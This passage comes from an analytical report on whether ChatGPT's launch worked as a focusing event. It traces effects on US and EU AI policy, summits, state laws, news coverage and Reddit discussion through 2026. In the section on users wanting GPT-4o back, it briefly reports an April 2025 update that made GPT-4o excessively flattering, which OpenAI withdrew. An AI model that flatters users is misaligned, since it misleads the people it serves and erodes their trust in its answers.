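| AI bills proposed in the US Congress, first count | 88 | 181 | – | – |
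| AI bills proposed in the US Congress, second count | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI laws passed by US states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |

The first counts come from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* and the second from the 2025 report. The 2025 report describes the differences as minor, but its figure for mentions in 2023 is 28 percent lower. Comparing the first count's 1,247 mentions in 2022 with the second's 1,889 in 2024 would therefore underestimate the growth. In the first count, both mentions and American bills roughly doubled in the year after the launch.

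The number of witnesses grew the most, about sevenfold in a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls this consistent with the arrival of generative AI in late 2022. GPT-4 and the experts' warnings, which both came in 2023, may also have contributed. References to AI in congressional committee reports grew much less, by 84 percent from the 2021–22 Congress to the next. A hearing is one of the easiest ways for a committee to respond to the news, so the hearing figures probably exaggerate how much of Congress's work had changed.

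Laws were much rarer. In 2024, members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills, and Congress passed four. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* discusses research by Heonuk Ha, who found that AI bills cluster around themes such as innovation, security, data governance and health care. Members may often have attached AI to subjects they already worked on, much as Kingdon would expect.

President Biden acted without Congress. In October 2023, he signed an executive order that required developers to report on advanced models and called for guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Downs expected the programmes created during a surge of attention to outlast it, but presidents can revoke executive orders, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

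### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, eleven months after the launch. The countries attending signed a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The declaration names no company or product, so ChatGPT's influence on it was indirect at most. Experts' warnings that spring are a more immediate explanation, since both the warnings and the summit concerned what future models might do. The European lawmakers had also called for a summit as early as 17 April.

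The summit had no finished policy to adopt, and its declaration was not legally binding. Even so, it led several countries to set up or announce AI safety institutes, and an international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

The agreement on safety did not last. At a later summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported.

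### Who used the opening?

The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the open letter, behaved much like one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. It wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, and the attention to ChatGPT gave it a much larger audience. The pause it asked for did not happen, but the Act did include duties for general-purpose models. The institute's contribution is hard to separate from that of the academics and lawmakers who wanted similar rules.

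Copyright owners also had complaints about AI before the Parliament added its disclosure rule. Getty Images was already suing over the use of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. That lawsuit was not about ChatGPT, but the rule covered language models too.

Technology companies may have gained the most. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats ChatGPT's launch and the spread of generative AI as a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. According to Signé's summary of the paper, these companies draw attention to some problems over others, such as the regulation of generative AI over AI ethics, present their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. They can influence all three of Kingdon's streams at once, whereas his entrepreneurs mostly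 wait for a window.

The congressional hearings support this only in part. Industry supplied 28 percent of witnesses in the Congress of 2021–22 and 27 percent in the next, so its share did not rise in the two years after the launch. It rose to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 25 to 15 percent. Stanford HAI describes industry as the largest group, though a mixed category that includes non-profit organisations was slightly larger, at 38 percent. Companies still appeared many more times because there were more hearings, and witness lists do not include private meetings with lobbyists.

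In Sweden, by contrast, academics seem to have led the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet. This is a preliminary finding from *Setting the AI Agenda*, which examined opinion articles in leading newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. The choice of opinion articles probably favours this result, since professors write many of them and politicians have other places to speak.

### Competition with China

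Rivalry with China, rather than ChatGPT, could explain some of the American interest in AI. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Between 2017 and 2025, 74 witnesses testified on national security and defence at congressional AI hearings, more than on any other subject except general AI governance.

But the launch also affected the rivalry. According to Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI quoted in The Washington Times (2024), Chinese officials had thought they might be level with the United States or even ahead, and ChatGPT "shattered that perception". The newspaper reports that the Communist Party then increased its support for the domestic industry. If Sheehan is right, China's response resembles South Korea's after AlphaGo, when a foreign success became a reason to spend money. This support was also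 government action, though it would not appear in a count of regulations.

### When AI became an election issue

People can worry about AI and still want the government to deal with something else first. In Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem in 2023 and 2024, Americans most often named the government, the economy, inflation and immigration, and AI ranked far below these. At least by this measure, the launch affected the media and policy agendas more than the public agenda, much as Sputnik had.

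The public may still have had some influence, since Schiff found in *Is technology governance changing* that it led policymakers' attention on AI's economic side. An earlier study by Barberá and colleagues, which Signé cites, found that the public did little to set policymakers' agendas across a wider range of subjects. Schiff's data predate the launch, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT increased the public's influence.

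By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become a campaign issue. Candidates talked about jobs, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills, which many people blamed on data centres. Voters can see these problems in their own lives, whereas they could hardly see the risks people discussed in December 2022. These concerns are only weakly linked to ChatGPT's launch. Its success encouraged companies to build data centres, for example, but a voter angry about an electricity bill in 2026 is reacting to the bill rather than to the launch.

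### Can later laws still be traced to the launch?

Birkland looked for an event's effects over two years, a period that for ChatGPT would end in November 2024. The AI Act falls within that period, as do most of the state laws that Stanford HAI counted for 2023 and 2024. But this timing doesn't show that the launch led to any of these laws, and many of the state laws address problems that have little to do with chatbots.

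Even the number of state AI laws is uncertain. *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 AI laws in 2025, up from 99 in 2024, and 1,208 AI bills, up from 634. Stanford HAI counts 150 laws in 2025, up from 131 in 2024. It includes any state law whose text contains the words "artificial intelligence", such as a Massachusetts law that allocates $1.26 billion to information technology, of which only $25 million is for AI.

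About a fifth of state AI bills in 2025, the largest group, concerned how public agencies buy and use AI, according to AEI's *More than 1,000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*. Colorado's law of May 2024 deals with discrimination by algorithms in areas such as hiring and housing, a worry much older than ChatGPT. Other states passed laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings of people. Five states had laws on deepfakes in elections before 2024, and 12 more passed them that year. ChatGPT did not create these problems, though it may have made legislators more willing to take up bills about them.

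The chatbot laws of 2025 are more closely connected to ChatGPT, but they also have more immediate causes. Utah regulated mental health chatbots in March. In October, California required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users are talking to AI and to have safety procedures for conversations about suicide. Stanford HAI reports that lawmakers had increased their scrutiny of such products after a widely publicised teenage suicide and lawsuits against AI companies. A death fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event far better than a product launch does, because people can readily argue that the law failed to protect the victim.

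Concern for children's safety also limited later attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to whether states would avoid conflicting laws. The order left states free to legislate on child safety and data centres, two of the subjects candidates campaigned on in 2026.

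## Did attention fade, and did later AI releases renew it?

News coverage of generative AI peaked in January 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's launch. It then fell by almost half but stayed several times higher than before the launch. Online discussion of ChatGPT seems to have kept growing into 2026. Some later releases renewed attention, and OpenAI's withdrawal of an old model drew one of the sharpest reactions.

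### How far did coverage fall?

Felix Simon, then a doctoral researcher, told Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 that news about new technologies often follows a hype cycle. Coverage begins with wild promises, then splits into utopian and dystopian stories, and becomes more nuanced after some months. "That's when the cycle starts to cool off again," he said, as quoted in SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. Downs also expected interest to decline, but he thought an issue would still get more attention than it had at the start.

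In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) collected 293,729 online articles from mainstream outlets around the world by searching headlines and opening lines in 32 languages for terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model". They found fewer than 1,000 articles a month throughout 2022 and about twelve times as many by June 2023. Coverage peaked in January 2024 and had nearly halved by March 2025.

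Even so, it did not return to its old level. At most 12,000 of the articles date from 2022, so the 31 months from January 2023 to July 2025 averaged at least 9,000 each, and the peak was at least that high. If the researchers measured the fall from the peak, March 2025 still had more than 4,500 articles, over four times as many as any month of 2022. Downs predicted roughly this for the last stage of his cycle.

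The search terms may exaggerate both the rise and the fall. Few journalists wrote "generative AI" before 2023, and by 2025 some may have gone back to writing just "AI". The search also left out "ChatGPT", so it missed articles that used only the product's name.

Zafar (2026), in *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, analyzed GDELT data on 141,509 articles about ChatGPT in more than 100 languages from the two years after the launch. Zafar found that coverage first focused on the product's novelty and then settled into a stable pattern, with much of it about education, professional work, governance and social inclusion. The total averages about 5,900 articles a month, almost the same rate as in Alipour and colleagues' GDELT sample from the first three months. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the two studies may have selected articles differently, but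 it gives no sign that coverage collapsed after the novelty wore off.

Zafar also found a more optimistic tone in Hindi, Urdu and Spanish than in Arabic and Russian, though comparisons of tone across languages are less reliable than the counts.

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examines 20,581 headlines about AI from August 2024 to July 2025. Coverage rose in October 2024 and January 2025, then declined gradually in mid-2025. One year of data is too little to show whether that decline was lasting or seasonal. The sample also ends a week before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

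Measures that extend into 2026 show online discussion rising. *ChatGPT*, a briefing for a journalism course at the University of Wisconsin, covers American online discussion of the product from January 2024 to 18 August 2026 and reports a volume trend of +97.4 percent. This single figure could reflect steady growth or one recent surge. In *The AI Hangover*, Dexter-Milling (2026) reported in March that online conversation about AI had never been higher. She was writing for Infegy, which sells social media analysis. AI may also have written some of the posts counted. Neither source isolates the effect of a particular release in 2026.

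These results may be compatible with the fall in news coverage. Newspapers may have lost interest while users kept talking, or both may have dipped in 2025 and recovered. Either way, attention to AI did not fade by 2026 the way Downs's fourth stage would suggest.

### Did new models change the tone?

Downs thought interest declines partly because people discover what solving a problem would require. If that had happened with AI, coverage should have become noticeably gloomier. Paluch (2026) tested this in a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, using 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, all containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". Software scored each article by its share of positive and negative words, and separately by its share of hopeful and threatening words about the future.

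Tone became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year, while language about the future became more hopeful by 0.026. Over seven years, each change adds up to about 0.2 standard deviations, which few readers would notice. The changes also went in opposite directions, so they are poor evidence of general disillusionment.

Paluch then compared the 30 days before and after the releases of GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT. The main test was whether the trend in tone changed at each release. It clearly did so only after GPT-3, when tone began to fall. ChatGPT's effect was not clearly different from that of the earlier models, and language about the future did not clearly change after any release.

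GPT-3's release probably caused little of the drop in tone that the result implies, which is about 0.8 standard deviations in a month. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed the release at the time. OpenAI published the model three days after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, and the pandemic was also in the news. Either could have made articles on almost any subject more negative.

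The lack of a clear effect for ChatGPT is also weak evidence that its launch left tone unchanged. Within the margin of error, tone could have ended the month anywhere from 1.3 standard deviations below its earlier trend to 0.4 above it. The test looked for a change in slope, so it would miss a sudden jump that then held steady. The study period ended on 30 December 2022, before most of the growth in coverage.

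After ChatGPT's launch, the trend in tone improved in left-leaning and centrist outlets and worsened in right-leaning ones, which could explain why the overall average hardly moved. But these estimates look unreliable. The estimate for centrist outlets around GPT-1, probably produced by a few unusual articles, implies a shift of almost eight standard deviations in a month, even though Paluch had already excluded articles more than three standard deviations from the average.

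### DeepSeek and the second Sputnik

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

DeepSeek's release had several of the features that helped earlier technologies become news. It was a surprise, journalists could present it as a contest between two countries, and anyone could download the app. It also did immediate harm to shareholders.

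The rise in AI headlines that month fits this account, but DeepSeek was not the only cause. On 21 January, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues, whose broader count includes DeepSeek among its main themes, found that coverage in January 2025 did not exceed the peak of a year earlier. So DeepSeek seems to have interrupted a decline in coverage without reversing it.

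DeepSeek had published V3, the model on which it built R1, only a few weeks earlier, and far fewer people noticed. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm* describes a 2026 book in which Amber Boydstun and colleagues ask why some events set off sustained coverage when very similar ones do not. R1 was a better model and had a popular app, but the fall in share prices probably mattered too, because it gave reporters who did not normally write about AI a reason to do so.

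### What renewed discussion on Reddit

In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of several events in the same communities. They used 122,506 conversations about AI from 80 Reddit forums, some for artists and designers and others for users of AI tools, between April 2022 and February 2025. A language model sorted the conversations by theme, and its labels matched those of human readers on 81 percent of a test set. The researchers then compared the month before each event with the month after.

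| Event | Theme | Conversations in the month before | Conversations in the month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | What AI can and cannot do | 17 | 285 |
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | Ethics | 70 | 276 |
| OpenAI adds DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, October 2023 | Sharing methods and feedback | 161 | 358 |
| Dispute over deepfakes made with ElevenLabs' voice software, January 2024 | Ethics | 147 | 216 |
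| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Ethics | 295 | 246 |

ChatGPT's launch had by far the largest proportional effect, but this comparison favours it. The starting numbers were tiny, and the sample includes r/ChatGPT, a forum that opened the day after the launch, so some of the increase comes from adding a new community.

The effect of DALL·E 3 was brief. By December 2023, conversations about methods and feedback had fallen back to 190. DeepSeek's release more than doubled these conversations, but those about ethics did not rise above their December level. Conversations about what AI can do had already tripled before DeepSeek's release, from 76 in July 2024 to 230 in December.

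The largest fall in conversations had little to do with AI. Between April and June 2023, Reddit's new charges for outside apps led to protests, and many forums temporarily closed. Conversations about how to use AI tools fell by 35 percent and those about ethics by 52 percent. From the totals alone, this could easily be mistaken for the start of the decline Downs described.

Practical questions about tools made up more than half of all conversations for most of the period, whatever was in the news. People asked how to install software, word a request or repair a distorted picture. New releases led to new questions, but people asked practical questions between releases too.

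### The model that users wanted back

Users of r/ChatGPT gradually came to treat ChatGPT as routine rather than new. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* covers 137,154 posts up to November 2025. Among requests for help, the share that asked how to use ChatGPT or sought general guidance fell from 61 percent in January 2023 to 26 percent in November 2025, while the share complaining that it did not work as expected rose from 17 to 32 percent. Users also speculated less about future models and about how the technology works.

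After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or feeling attached to it became steadily more common. The researchers estimate that their monitoring method could have detected this trend by October 2024, but the subject did not draw major public attention until 2025. In April that year, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users shared examples widely, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

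The reaction was larger in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models that users could choose. The forum received 4,898 posts in about a week, or 600 to 700 a day, compared with an average of 125 a day over the three years. At least 27 percent of these posts expressed hatred of a version of the product, complained about losing GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. At least three in ten of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment, although such uses made up only about 2 percent of messages in OpenAI's data. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

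The removal of GPT-4o fits Birkland's definition better than ChatGPT's launch did in one respect, because a definable group of people lost something they valued on a particular day. GPT-4o's release had changed how people used ChatGPT, but too gradually for people to react to a single moment. These figures come from a forum for ChatGPT's users, so they show little about how much everyone else cared.

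### Why has attention lasted?

One explanation is that new events keep arriving before interest in the last one has faded. SAN compares AI coverage to a shockwave that follows each announcement. This explanation is hard to test because AI companies announce something almost every week, so nearly any rise in coverage will fall near an announcement.

The record month for coverage, January 2024, is a problem for this explanation because none of the main subjects was a major new model. They were predictions for the year, a Samsung phone with Google's AI, a World Health Organization warning about AI in health care, and Microsoft overtaking Apple as the world's most valuable company. GPT-4o's release did contribute to a later peak in May 2024, as did the EU's adoption of the AI Act.

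A second explanation is daily use, since people who rely on a chatbot have something to discuss even when there is no news. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimates that more than a billion people use AI each month, and that about four in five users of the leading chatbots outside China use ChatGPT. On r/ChatGPT, around half of each day's posts come from first-time posters, so a small group of enthusiasts cannot account for most of the discussion.

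But discussion has not grown in proportion to use. ChatGPT's weekly users increased sevenfold between November 2023 and July 2025, yet the number of posts on the forum did not grow with its membership. Posts about ordinary uses such as programming became rarer, either because these uses no longer seemed worth mentioning or because people had moved to specialised forums. Daily use seems to keep some conversation going while making the technology itself less remarkable.

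Money and institutions best explain why news coverage stayed well above its old level. Once companies have invested heavily in AI, business reporters have to cover their results whether or not a new model has appeared. Two of the five main themes in the headlines from 2024 and 2025 concerned shares, investment or market growth. Paluch also cites *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (Jain and Ranganathan, 2025), which found that governance, regulation and investment became more prominent after 2022. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), an article on how ChatGPT became so hyped, argues that the peak seems to have passed but that the hype has already led to policies and commitments that are hard to undo.

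Downs expected the public agencies founded during a surge of concern to help sustain interest in an issue. For AI, the institutions that do this are mostly private companies, and investors can withdraw much faster than a parliament can repeal a law. If these companies failed, that would also make news, but probably not for long. Attention to ChatGPT also helped attract the investment that now sustains interest in AI.

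Comparing weeks with and without a major release could partly separate these explanations. If coverage stays high in weeks without one, releases cannot be what sustains it. The January 2024 peak suggests that coverage would stay high, but a single month is weak evidence.

### Has the public become numb?

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that focusing events have lost some of their power since COVID-19. It attributes this to the pandemic, which brought so much information, falsehood and political division that later events, and the stories told about them, made less of an impression. The paper compares a year of Google searches for each of 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after it. Public interest was significantly lower in the two later groups.

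Six hurricanes per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in how many people they threaten. Google Trends shows only relative popularity, so interest in a storm can also appear to fall because people search more for other things.

ChatGPT was released almost three years after the pandemic began, yet news coverage and searches both rose steeply within two months. The hurricane study does not cover product launches, but this reaction would be hard to explain if the pandemic had exhausted people's general capacity to notice sudden events.

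Repetition is a more plausible cause of numbness to AI, since new models may draw less response as they become more frequent. Birkland suspected the same of school shootings. GPT-4 did not lift news coverage above its February 2023 peak, and no later event in the Reddit comparison had as large an effect as ChatGPT. Dexter-Milling describes growing unease, distrust and fatigue in online conversations about AI. But she also found a record number of those conversations, and numb people would presumably talk about AI less.

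Competition between events could also make each new release seem less important. Yeo and Knox (2019), in *Public Attention to a Local Disaster Versus Competing Focusing Events*, used Google searches to study the 2016 flood in Louisiana, which struck during the Rio Olympics and a presidential campaign. AI releases now compete with other AI news, as DeepSeek's did with Stargate. If people were becoming numb, total attention to AI should fall as releases become more frequent, whereas competition alone could let the total hold steady or grow while each release received a smaller share. The growth in online discussion up to 2026 fits competition better, although the evidence for that growth comes from a company's data and a course briefing.
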